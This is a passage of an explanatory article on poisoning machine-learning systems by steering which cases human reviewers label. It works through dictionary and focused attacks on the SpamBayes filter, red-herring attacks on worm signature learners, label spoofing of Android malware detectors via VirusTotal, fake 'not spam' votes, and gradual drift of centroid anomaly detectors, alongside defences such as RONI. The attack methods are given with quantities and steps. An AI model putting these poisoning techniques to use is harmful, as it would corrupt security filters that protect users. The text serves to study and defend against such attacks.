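# How attackers steer learning systems by controlling which cases human reviewers label

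## How a deployed system learns from its reviewers, and what an outsider can change

Spam filters, malware detectors and payment-fraud systems keep learning after deployment because the messages, files and purchases they process keep changing. Much of their training data consists of human judgements. An analyst takes a suspicious file apart and records that it is malicious, an investigator looks into a purchase and records that it was genuine, and engineers retrain the model on those records. People can review only a small share of incoming cases, so some procedure has to choose which ones they see. Outsiders, a few of them hostile, supply the cases it chooses from. Anyone who can send cases to such a system therefore has some influence over what people review, and through that over what the system learns, even when every label is correct.

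Security researchers have worked on parts of this problem for about twenty years. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists the first attacks on training data as those in 2006 on software that generated signatures for computer worms and in 2008 on spam classifiers. Learning from human reviewers has since spread beyond security. Companies retrain chatbots on users' ratings, and some software agents learn from their operators' approvals.

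### From an incoming case to a changed model

Card fraud detection illustrates the loop clearly because its reviewers work to a daily quota. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system in which transactions arrive one at a time or in small batches. This sequence is called the *stream*, and anyone who makes a purchase adds to it. A model gives each transaction a risk score, and the system acts on that score. A model of this kind divides the space of possible cases into regions, and the *decision boundary* is the surface where its classification changes.

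The system raises a small, fixed number of alerts a day, called the *labelling budget*. The *selection rule* (often called an "acquisition function" in research papers) chooses which transactions to flag. Investigators, the *reviewers* (often called "oracles" or "annotators"), then check those transactions and label each one as fraud or not. Their labels train a "feedback" classifier, and the system combines its score with that of a second, "delayed" classifier, using an adjustable weight. The slightly changed model then scores the next transaction.

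Human reviewers can label only a limited number of cases. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that investigators have little time and that false alerts wear them out, so most of the cases the system sends them need to be fraud. In malware work, according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), labelling a program requires either a specialist to reverse-engineer it or a slow run in a sealed test environment, and neither scales. These limits have led to interest in *active learning*, in which the system picks the cases for labelling. *Trident* (2026) calls it the predominant answer in malware detection to *concept drift*, meaning change over time in the cases a system meets or in their correct labels. Experts periodically label a batch of new samples, and engineers add the batch to the training set and retrain the system.

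Systems use quite different rules to select cases for review. For fraud, the obvious rule is to pick the cases with the highest risk scores. *Uncertainty sampling* picks the cases the model is least certain about, which are those nearest its decision boundary. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) call it the simplest and most common rule in *Adversarial Learning*. Malware teams often use a *drift detector*, which flags cases, or whole periods, that no longer resemble the training data. Some systems also learn from cases nobody reviewed, by treating the model's own prediction, called a *pseudo-label*, as if a person had supplied it.

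### What the reviewer controls

Write $x$ for everything the model can see about a case and $y$ for its correct label. Let $q(x)$ be how often cases like $x$ turn up in the stream, and $s(x)$ the chance that the selection rule sends such a case to a reviewer. A careful reviewer returns labels with their true probabilities, $P(y\mid x)$. The labelled cases on which the model trains then follow

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\;\propto\;q(x)\,s(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

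A perfect reviewer guarantees only the last factor. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) gives the standard treatment of $s$. If selection depends only on $x$, cases with the same $x$ have the same label probabilities whether or not they are selected, so selection distorts only the mix of cases. In a system that keeps learning, $q$ and $s$ both change over time. Most selection rules use the current model's scores, so a change in the model changes which cases reviewers see next.

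An attacker may be able to influence any of the three factors. Sending cases changes $q$, and anyone with an email account can do this to somebody's spam filter. If the attacker supplies a share $\alpha$ of the stream, with a distribution $a(x)$ of their choosing, then $q(x)=(1-\alpha)\,q_0(x)+\alpha\,a(x)$, where $q_0$ is the distribution of everyone else's traffic.

An attacker who can influence selection changes $s$, or at least whose cases get the review slots. Sending cases may be enough, since with a fixed budget a case that looks uncertain or novel pushes another out of the queue. The attacker can also target the selection tool itself. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a drift detector together with the malware classifier beside it in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, and found that attacks on classifiers work differently against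 the detector.

An attacker who controls labels changes $P(y\mid x)$ itself. Bribed or careless reviewers can give an attacker this control, but *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a route open to any outsider. Some malware detectors take their training labels from antivirus software. The attacker alters files so that the antivirus label flips, then submits them through the normal public channels, without needing to know anything about the detector that will later train on them. That detector may then classify the original malware as harmless, or flag a harmless program as malware, which the paper calls defamation. Replacing the antivirus software with a person who examined each file properly would close this route but leave $q$ and $s$ as open to attack as before.

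### The usual taxonomy and what it leaves out

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, sets out the classification of attacks that most later work builds on. *Causative* attacks, now more often called *poisoning*, influence training, while *exploratory* attacks, now more often called *evasion*, exploit a trained model's mistakes without changing the model. *Integrity* attacks let harm through as false negatives, and *availability* attacks cause false alarms, usually enough to hurt legitimate users. Either kind can target one message or one victim, or cause errors indiscriminately.

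An attacker can poison a model by adding only correctly labeled examples (a *clean-label* attack). NIST treats this labeling constraint as a limit on what the attacker controls. Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, a learned link between a hidden pattern, called the trigger, and an output the attacker chooses. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) point out that a backdoor attacker wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, because a visible loss of accuracy would reveal the attack.

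Nelson already recognised that careful hand labelling can stop an attacker from choosing the labels. He also assumed that outsiders can usually create only malicious cases. This assumption fits virus writers reasonably well but fits customers poorly, because customers can send as many honest requests as they can afford, and those requests can also do damage.

A second gap is that NIST's list of six attacker capabilities, which includes control of training data, control of test data and query access, omits influence over which cases get a label. Miller, Hu and colleagues come closer to describing this capability. They distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones with contrived features, and show experimentally that an attacker can degrade an active learner even when its reviewers make no mistakes.

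Attackers also differ in what they know. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli divide that knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A *white-box* attacker knows all four, so this case serves as a worst-case test. A *grey-box* attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, collects similar data, and trains a stand-in model to practise on. A *black-box* attacker can only send queries and observe the outputs, although Biggio and Roli argue that even this attacker knows the system's purpose and roughly what kind of information it uses. To steer a review queue, an attacker also needs some idea of the rule that selects cases for review.

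How much attackers know is disputed. Miller, Hu and colleagues argue that full knowledge of a classifier is plausible only for an insider, or where the operator uses a public model outside any security setting. Some defenders, however, freely give away a lot of information. *Trident* cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

### Why correct labels can still mislead

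Suppose from here on that reviewers never err. The plainest trouble left is scarcity. Estimates are steadier where $s(x)$ is high and shakier where it is low, so an attacker who draws the budget towards one kind of case leaves the model guessing about the others. This harm fades as labels accumulate, provided that every kind of case keeps some chance of review and the model is capable of representing the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) puts a rate on it. For a large set of such problems, ordinary training on a skewed mix gives a prediction loss that shrinks roughly like

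$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, and $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how much a typical case reveals about the model's parameters in the training mix and in the traffic that matters. No other method improves on this by more than a constant factor. An attacker who stuffs the mix with uninformative cases can make the numerator very large. That raises the price of accuracy without changing where the learning ends up.

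A model too simple for its task can learn a different function when the mix of training data changes, even if every data point is exactly right. For example, the straight line that best fits the curve $y=x^2$ is $x-\tfrac16$ when the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$ when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. At $x=0$, the second line is off by thirteen times as much as the first. More data from the same range would not correct either line. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* for kernel ridge regression, a method that covers models from straight lines to very flexible curves. The fitted model converges to whichever available approximation of the truth is best on the training mix, so anyone who shifts $q(x)s(x)$ changes what counts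 as best.

Zadrozny had seen something similar in census data. She made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample, then tested on everyone. With logistic regression, the extra error caused by the bias shrank as the sample grew, but with naive Bayes, which treats features as independent once the label is known, the error rate rose as biased examples were added. She concluded that only some algorithms are immune to selection bias. *An Improved Categorization of Classifier’s Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, which she wrote with Fan, Davidson and others, revised that conclusion. It found that the same algorithm can be immune on one dataset and vulnerable on another, depending on whether the models it can express include the true one. Large neural networks come closer to meeting that condition, which should make them less sensitive to the bias, though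 Gogolashvili and colleagues warn that even very flexible models can miss the truth.

Selection can do all this without an attacker. *Two faces of active learning*, by Dasgupta, gives an example in which cases lie along a line in four clumps that hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data, from left to right. The first clump is negative, the second is positive, the third is negative in its left half and positive in its right, and the fourth is positive. The model is a single cut-off, with negative to the left and positive to the right. The best cut-off is just before the second clump and gets 2.5% of cases wrong. But a small random sample will probably come entirely from the two big clumps, which puts the first cut-off in the third clump. From then on, uncertainty sampling requests labels only from that clump. The learner settles at 5% error, even with infinitely many correct labels, because no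 reviewer ever sees the second clump.

Missing features are a different problem, and a more flexible model does not cure it. Let $u$ be something a reviewer can find out and the model cannot see. Then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P(u\mid x).$$

Reviewers get $P(y\mid x,u)$ right every time. But the attacker chooses which cases to send, and so changes $P(u\mid x)$, the mix of hidden features $u$ among cases that look alike to the model. This shifts the average label for those cases, even though each label is correct. Zadrozny gives a corresponding condition for selection, which is that the model's inputs must include whatever drives the choice of cases. Otherwise, one "cannot hope to learn" from the selected sample alone.

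Pseudo-labels also let errors reinforce themselves, because a mistaken verdict on an unreviewed case becomes training data that supports the mistake. Dasgupta describes an algorithm that infers labels safely. It keeps every candidate classifier still compatible with the evidence and infers a label only when all of them agree. An inferred label may still be wrong, but it counts equally against every remaining candidate, so their ranking doesn't change. The proof assumes that cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and an attacker who adapts what they send breaks that assumption.

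Correct labels on chosen cases do no lasting harm when the model can express the truth, its inputs contain what matters, every kind of case keeps some chance of review (a random spot check is enough), and the labels keep coming. Even when the model is too simple, there is a standard correction for selection. Zadrozny proves that if the operator knows $s(x)$ and it is never zero, weighting each labelled case in inverse proportion to $s(x)$ restores the stream's mix of cases, $q(x)$. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) builds weights of this kind for active learning, and also finds that the uncorrected bias can help neural networks with little data. The weighting is an incomplete defence because $q(x)$ includes the attacker's cases.

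### A refund desk

In this invented example, a shop uses software to sort refund requests by pattern, and one pattern is "unopened item, sent back within a week". A clerk opens each box and approves or refuses the refund. The software estimates each pattern's approval rate as the fraction of reviewed requests that the clerk approved. Once the estimate reaches 95%, the software approves that pattern automatically and the boxes go straight to the warehouse. So far the clerk has approved 2 requests in the unopened-item pattern and refused 2.

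An attacker buys 36 items and sends them all back, unopened, within a week. The clerk opens 36 boxes, finds 36 items and rightly approves 36 refunds. The estimate is now

$$\frac{2+36}{4+36}=\frac{38}{40}=0.95.$$

Thirty-five honest requests would have fallen just short, at 37/39. In general, with $a$ approvals and $b$ refusals on record and a threshold $t$, the attacker needs at least $tb/(1-t)-a$ honest requests. A threshold of 99% would have raised the number to 196, and ten earlier refusals instead of two would have raised it to 188. Either change makes the attack more expensive, but the cost is still mostly postage. The attacker does not need to know the threshold if refunds that used to take three days start to arrive within seconds, because the change in speed shows that the threshold has been crossed.

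After that the attacker sends back empty boxes. In the taxonomy, this is a clean-label integrity attack on training. The missing feature $u$ is the contents of the box, which the clerk could see but the software never could. All forty labels are correct, and 95% accurately describes the forty requests behind it. But $s(x)$ has dropped to zero for this pattern, so the refusals that would lower the estimate never arrive. Real fraud systems have the same problem with requests they reject automatically. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* observes that automatically blocking suspected fraud hides the labels that would otherwise have come back. If the shop's software also counts its own automatic approvals as approvals, a hundred empty boxes raise the estimate to 138/140, or about 98.6%.

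## Training examples supplied by spammers and malware authors

The simplest system to attack has no selection rule, so everything that arrives is labelled and added to the training set. In the notation above, $s(x)$ is 1 for every case, and attackers influence learning only through what they send. Email filters of the 2000s came close to this. Many people trained their filter on all the mail they received, and a spammer could add to that mail at almost no cost. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that about a hundred extra messages, all correctly labelled as spam, could make a popular filter misfile more than a third of its owner's legitimate mail.

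### How SpamBayes scores a message

Their target was SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. It splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers, and it records whether a token occurs, not how often. For each token $w$ it compares how common the token is in spam with how common it is in legitimate mail:

$$P(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

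Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain $w$. A token that has turned up only once would score exactly 0 or 1 on this formula, so the filter pulls every score towards a neutral ½. With the default settings, and with $N(w)$ for the number of training messages that contain the token, the final token score is

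$$f(w)=\frac{\tfrac12+N(w)\,P(w)}{1+N(w)}.$$

To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its tokens, the ones with scores furthest from ½, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It pools them with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent significance tests. If $n$ tokens remain and $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, then

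$$S=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w\ln f(w)\Big),\qquad H=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w\ln\big(1-f(w)\big)\Big),\qquad I=\frac{1+S-H}{2}.$$

$S$ approaches 1 when the tokens look like spam and $H$ approaches 1 when they look legitimate, so $I$ runs from 0 to 1. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate if $I$ is up to 0.15 and spam if $I$ is above 0.9. It labels the rest "unsure", and the user has to sort those by hand.

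Nelson traces the filter's weakness to two of its assumptions. The filter scores each token separately, so an attacker can target thousands at once with little interference between them. It also counts only the tokens present in a message as evidence, so the scores of rare words depend on very few examples.

New spam raises a word's score much more when the filter has rarely seen the word. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a client's surname has appeared in one legitimate message and no spam. Its score is 0.25, which weakly suggests legitimate mail. If 101 new spam messages all contain the surname, its score rises to about 0.99. If they also contain a common word, previously found in 2,500 of the legitimate messages and 1,000 of the spam, that word's score rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. Most people's mail contains many words as rare as the surname.

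### The dictionary attack

Putting a word into a spam message raises that word's spam score, has little effect on the scores of other words, and generally raises the score of any later message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim therefore does best to include every possible word. No message can contain them all, but a dictionary of the victim's language comes reasonably close. The attacker might hope that the victim will get tired of retrieving real mail from the spam folder, turn off the filter, and see the advertising it used to catch.

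Nelson and colleagues assumed a fairly limited attacker, who could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and whose messages all went into training as spam. Careful labelling by hand does not help, because the messages really are unsolicited mail from strangers and may well carry an ordinary advertisement. Training only on the filter's mistakes may not help either, because an attacker may be able to design messages that the current filter gets wrong.

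For the main experiment, the researchers drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the Enron company's email. They added attack messages, retrained the filter and tested it on mail that was not in the training set. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of a standard English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, a network of discussion groups where people also use slang and misspell words. A third simulated the ideal attack by including every token.

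With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training mail, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages, counting "unsure" as an error. When Nelson reran the experiment for a 2010 dissertation, the Usenet list caused 37% to be misclassified, the spelling dictionary 18%, a shorter list of 25,000 Usenet words 19%, and the ideal attack 96%. Later accounts sometimes cite a larger share of attack messages. Miller and colleagues, for instance, describe huge false-alarm rates with as little as 5% of the training data, but the original experiment found serious damage at 1%.

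The attack messages were only 1% of the training mail by count, but they were very long. The 204 messages in the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the mail they were added to. One possible defense is to limit message length. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, although Nelson points out that the collection's editors had removed many attachments. Nelson also points out that an attacker could spread the dictionary over more messages. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, however, giving each of 90,000 words the same exposure would take 18 times as many messages, or about 15% of the training mail.

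It is uncertain whether spammers ever did this on purpose. Nelson reprints several messages that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010 and considers them strong evidence of possible attacks. The messages were strings of unrelated words and advertised nothing. Far too few arrived to poison a large commercial provider's filter.

### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows what the victim is about to receive needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees, and perhaps stock phrases common in that trade's bids. Once the filter has trained on this spam, the real bid looks like spam to it. They call this a focused attack.

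To test the attack, they picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and let the attacker guess some of the words in each. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. (Three hundred is 6% of 5,000, although the paper prints 16%.) The attack did even better in Nelson's later version, which used larger inboxes and only targets with more than 100 tokens. When the attacker knew half the target's tokens, 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000 caused the filter to label the target "spam" or "unsure" more than 90% of the time.

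Partial knowledge suffices partly because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words a lot and lowers the others only slightly. The other scores fall because each attack message adds to the total count of spam without adding to the count for words it leaves out. Focused attack messages are also ordinary in length, so a size limit would not catch them.

### Red herrings in worm signatures

Two years before this attack on spam filters, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, used correctly labelled examples to attack Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer worms from samples of their network traffic. A worm can scramble most of its code from one copy to the next, but some byte strings have to stay the same or the break-in fails. One of Polygraph's methods looks for these strings by collecting every string that appears in all the worm samples so far, then blocks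 traffic that contains the whole set.

The attacker adds strings that the worm does not need, called red herrings. In the "dropped" version of the attack, every copy of the worm starts out with the same 400 red herrings, and all 400 end up in the signature. The attacker then leaves one out. The signature misses every new copy until the system captures one and learns that the missing string is not essential. The attacker then leaves out another.

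A "randomised" version avoids having to watch for signature updates. Each copy includes each of $\alpha$ unnecessary strings with probability $p$. After $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^s$ of the strings will have appeared every time by chance, so the signature demands all of those, and the share of new copies that it misses is

$$F(s)=1-p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}.$$

With 400 strings and $p=0.995$, the signature still misses about 70% of worms after 100 correctly labelled samples. The researchers built this version into a real exploit against a web server, using 800 bytes of padding that the exploit needed anyway. The measured error rates matched the formula.

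They also modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. Without red herrings, a worm that scrambled everything it could would infect 4,990 machines before the system had the five samples it needed. With the dropped red herrings, it would infect 330,000. The model favoured the defenders by assuming that each new signature reached every machine instantly and that the worm scanned addresses at random, although attackers have better methods.

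These attacks depended on the method requiring a complete match. Another system, Hamsa, which stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false alarms, missed 5% of worms where Polygraph missed 70%. Red herrings also failed against Polygraph's Bayesian method, which resembled SpamBayes. That method counted an extra suspicious string as extra evidence, and it set its threshold by the false-alarm rate on legitimate traffic, which the red herrings did not change.

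Newsome and colleagues found another way to attack the Bayesian method. For each string in a sample, the method calculates how many times more common that string is in worms than in legitimate traffic, then multiplies these ratios to get a score. Suppose the attacker finds ten strings that usually occur together in one kind of legitimate request, each present in 5% of normal traffic, and puts a random three of them into each copy of the worm. Each string is now in 30% of worms, six times its normal rate. A legitimate request with all ten scores $6^{10}$, while a worm scores $6^3$ multiplied by the contribution of its essential strings. The legitimate request scores higher unless those essential strings are rarer than about one in 280,000 in normal traffic.

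The operator then has to either block that kind of legitimate request or let all the worms through, and more samples of the same worm will not help. The researchers suggest that a spammer could do the same with a profession's jargon or the vocabulary of job offers. A user might then hesitate to mark the message as spam, for fear of what the filter would learn from it.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

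A defender can check whether a message would damage the filter before training on it. Nelson and colleagues proposed a test for this called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains one small filter with the suspect message and one without, then compares their accuracy on mail whose labels the defender trusts. It repeats this with several random samples and discards the message if including it makes the filter markedly less accurate.

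In the first trial, each small filter was trained on 20 messages and tested on 50, and this was done five times. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught all the attack messages without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary ones. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that the scheme might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, reported probably already doing something like it by intuition, on the few occasions when a filter needed training by hand.

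In Nelson's larger trial, on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, RONI again caught every dictionary attack. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training mail, the Usenet list cut the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised to 47%, and RONI brought it back to 95%. When there was no attack, RONI threw out about 3% of ordinary messages. The filter then recognised 95% of legitimate mail instead of 98%, but it caught 87% of spam instead of 80%.

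The test mostly failed against focused attacks. It rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. With full knowledge, the attacker got 66% of targets filed as spam and another 13% as unsure. The test failed because it checks the filter on trusted mail that has already arrived, while a focused attack is meant to corrupt how the filter classifies one future message.

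RONI also needs a lot of computation, since the defender has to train several filters for every candidate message. It can also slow down legitimate learning, which is a more awkward problem. The first examples of a new kind of spam may look more like normal mail than like old spam, so training on them may make a filter do worse on the older test messages. RONI will then discard the examples that are most useful for recognizing the new spam.

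A second defence in the 2008 paper reset the filter's two thresholds after each round of training, because an attack that raises all scores should leave their order mostly intact. In the trial, the filter classified no legitimate messages as spam. But even at 1% contamination, it marked nearly all the real spam as "unsure", so users would have gained little from it.

### Were the targets too easy?

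Miller and colleagues objected in 2017 that this research had attacked weak systems with no defences. They argued that a dictionary message looks strange even for spam, so a filter with an "unknown" category could put it there and never train on it. They also blamed the filters' use of a single set of word statistics for all spam, even though spam varies widely. If a filter used a mixture of models and added a new one when something unfamiliar appeared, the attack messages would get their own model and the others would be unaffected. Once the attack stopped, that model would gradually matter less and the operator could delete it.

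This seems right for the dictionary attack, which depends on messages that no ordinary sender would write. It is less convincing for the focused attack, where each message is of normal length and might pass for slightly odd marketing. Miller and colleagues suggested the mixture, but they tested a different problem, in which an attacker interferes with active learning. They also describe the red herring as an attack on naive Bayes filters, although Newsome and colleagues had found that Polygraph's Bayesian method withstood it and the exact-match method did not.

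They also doubted that attackers could control as much of the training data as the experiments assumed. How much an attacker can control depends on whose filter it is. Someone with 10,000 stored messages, half of them already spam, would hardly notice another hundred, an increase of 1%. For a provider that trains one filter on the mail of millions of people, 1% of the training data is an enormous number of messages, and sending them would give the provider many chances to notice.

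### Labels an attacker can provoke

Nelson also tested an attack in which the correct label was open to dispute, unlike in the attacks above. The spammer sends "pseudospam" messages, which combine text from a source such as a newspaper article with the headers of the spammer's usual mailings. Some recipients will see nothing offensive in a message and leave it in the inbox, where it becomes a training example of legitimate mail. The filter also trains on the headers, so it learns to associate them with legitimate mail. When pseudospam made up 1% of the training messages, the filter failed to classify more than 80% of the spammer's later advertising as spam, compared with about 10% before the attack. The attack had much less effect if recipients recognised the messages as spam, although errors on other spam still rose to nearly 15% when pseudospam made up a larger share of training.

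Attackers have more control when the reviewer is software whose behavior they can study. Developers of Android malware detectors often take their training labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through dozens of antivirus engines, and count an app as malicious if enough engines flag it. *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, described earlier, exploits this dependence. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested a particularly easy way to exploit it, which they call label spoofing.

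Antivirus engines recognise much known malware by its fingerprint, even where it can do no harm. The researchers collected tiny malicious files, one of them a 55-byte image file, and hid them in the resource folder of harmless apps, which still worked as before. Three widely used tools that turn apps into data for malware detectors, Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan, ignore that folder. A detector's training data would therefore describe a harmless app labelled "malware", with no trace of the file that caused the label.

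They uploaded 160 of these altered apps to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, by an average of about 13 of 62 engines. They also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them, so the hidden file was clearly responsible. Whether the resulting label is wrong depends partly on definitions, since the engines had correctly detected known malware, but an analyst who examined what the app does would call it harmless.

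To avoid contaminating public data, Lan and colleagues simulated the next stage, the poisoning. They trained five detectors on about 33,000 apps, half of them malicious. In one experiment they changed the labels of harmless apps that made up 1% of the training set. In another they targeted only TikTok, adding five near-copies of it labelled as malware, or 0.015% of the training set. The results depend heavily on the detector and on how many false alarms its operator will accept.

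| Detector | Malware caught at 0.1% false alarms, before → after 1% poisoning | Malware caught at 1% false alarms, before → after 1% poisoning | Runs in which five copies got TikTok flagged, at 0.1% / 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% → 56.9% | 92.4% → 91.4% | 0% / 100% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% → 83.9% | 96.5% → 96.0% | 0% / 100% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% → 43.3% | 90.3% → 88.3% | 60% / 80% |
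| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% → 56.4% | 85.8% → 85.0% | 90% / 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% → 66.0% | 88.4% → 88.5% | 80% / 100% |

The paper's abstract calls the effect of 1% poisoning denial of service, which is too strong for most of these detectors. At a 1% false-alarm rate, none of them lost more than two percentage points. The neural network lost almost twelve points at the stricter setting, but its results there also varied by more than thirteen points between training runs. Larger doses did real damage, and at 10% poisoning and the stricter setting, the neural network caught only about 6% of malware.

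The attack on TikTok is more worrying. At the looser setting, five bad examples in about 33,000 were nearly always enough, and the detectors' overall accuracy hardly changed. The attack resembles the focused attack on email, and a test like RONI would probably miss it for the same reason, unless the trusted quiz included TikTok. An operator could make sure the quiz included the most popular apps, but that wouldn't protect small developers.

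Lan and colleagues tried a different defence, which discards a training example if its nearest neighbours in the data mostly carry the other label. With 100 copies of TikTok in the training set, each copy's nearest neighbours were other copies with the same label, which counted in favour of keeping it. At the defence's looser setting, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs. On clean data, the stricter setting cut the share of malware that the MaMaDroid detector caught from 59% to 35% or less.

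A more promising check uses the fact that altering an app breaks its developer's digital signature. Antivirus companies could keep a list of the signatures of well-known legitimate apps, which the researchers think would protect some apps. But this works by recognising the genuine versions, so the companies would still need another way to keep altered copies out of the training data.

### False "not spam" reports

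Mail providers have faced a more direct version of the problem, in which spammers supply the labels themselves. A webmail service that learns from its "not spam" button accepts labels from anyone with an account, and a spammer can have many accounts. Bursztein (2018), who was then leading anti-abuse research at Google, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common form of data poisoning his team saw was "model skewing", in which attackers try to pollute the training data.

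Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, described how spammers used bots to control large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts, which sent spam and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived. The false votes led filters to treat the messages as legitimate, so the addresses that sent them could keep sending spam for longer. Unlike the dictionary attack, this one requires false labels, and a provider that could tell real users from bots would have a good defence against it. Services that retrain chatbots on users' ratings also have to tell real users from bots.

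In 2010, Microsoft sued the Connecticut spammer Boris Mizhen and several of his companies for sending unwanted mail to Hotmail users and manipulating the service's filters with "not spam" reports from phony accounts (Virus Bulletin, 2010). Mizhen had settled an earlier Microsoft suit over Hotmail spam by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop. This time, an associate argued that the messages were not spam and pointed out that many users had moved them out of their junk folders.

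## Shifting a detector that keeps adapting to its traffic

Many intrusion detectors learn without human labels. An anomaly detector builds a model of normal traffic and raises an alarm when something falls too far outside it. Normal traffic changes with the time of day and with every new application, so operators let the detector retrain on recent traffic, usually leaving out whatever it has flagged. Each case the detector classifies as normal then gets that classification as a pseudo-label. If $s(x)$ now stands for the chance that a case enters training, it is 1 for cases the detector accepts and 0 for those it flags.

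Training a detector only on traffic it accepts as normal keeps the attacks it catches from influencing it, but an attacker can still shift it gradually. The attacker sends harmless traffic that is only slightly unusual, waits for the detector to absorb it, and then sends something a little more unusual. Bhargava and Clifton (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks against Anomaly Detection Techniques*, describe the general pattern, in which carefully crafted benign samples cause drift until the detector classifies the real attack as normal traffic. Hand labelling would not obviously help, since an expert would also call those samples harmless.

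### A sphere that follows its traffic

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, work out how fast an attacker can shift one of the simplest detectors in use. The detector represents each request as a point $x$ whose coordinates are measurements, such as how often each short string of bytes occurs. It averages $n$ training points to get a centre $c$, and accepts a new point if $\lVert x-c\rVert\le r$, where $r$ is a fixed radius. The accepted region is therefore a sphere, but the same arithmetic works after a transformation of the data (a kernel), and a sphere in the transformed space can correspond to a complicated shape in the original one.

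The detector moves its centre slightly towards each point it accepts and does not change when it rejects one. Its radius stays fixed, partly because attackers could poison the radius too if the detector learned it.

The attacker wants to use a particular exploit, which lies at a point $A$ outside the sphere. They can add traffic but cannot alter or remove anyone else's. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre at every step. They consider this realistic because anyone who can listen to the protected service's traffic can compute nearly the same average.

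Let $a$ be the direction from the original centre $c_0$ to $A$, as a vector of length 1. After $i$ attack points, the attacker's progress, measured in radii, is

$$D_i=\frac{(c_i-c_0)\cdot a}{r}.$$

If $A$ lies three radii from the original centre, the attacker must move the centre two radii toward $A$ so that the edge of the sphere reaches it.

Suppose first that the detector keeps all its data and that the attacker sends all the new traffic. Write the next attack point as $c_i+b$. The detector ignores anything outside the sphere, so $b$ can be at most $r$ long. The new point is one of $n+i+1$ in the average, which gives

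$$D_{i+1}=D_i+\frac{1}{n+i+1}\cdot\frac{b\cdot a}{r}.$$

The product $b\cdot a$ is largest when $b=ra$. The best attack point therefore sits on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. A shorter step would move the centre less, a sideways step would waste some of its length, and the detector would reject a longer one. The gain from this step doesn't depend on where the centre has got to, so repeating it is also the best plan for the whole attack. Adding up the steps gives

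$$D_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\;\le\;\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Each new point moves the average less than the one before, because the average includes more data. To reach a displacement $D$, the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points, a number that grows exponentially with $D$. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006, and it seemed to favor defenders.

Most adaptive detectors, however, forget old data. If the detector keeps a fixed window of $n$ points, each new point has a weight of $1/n$ however long the attack has lasted, and the displacement is simply

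$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}.$$

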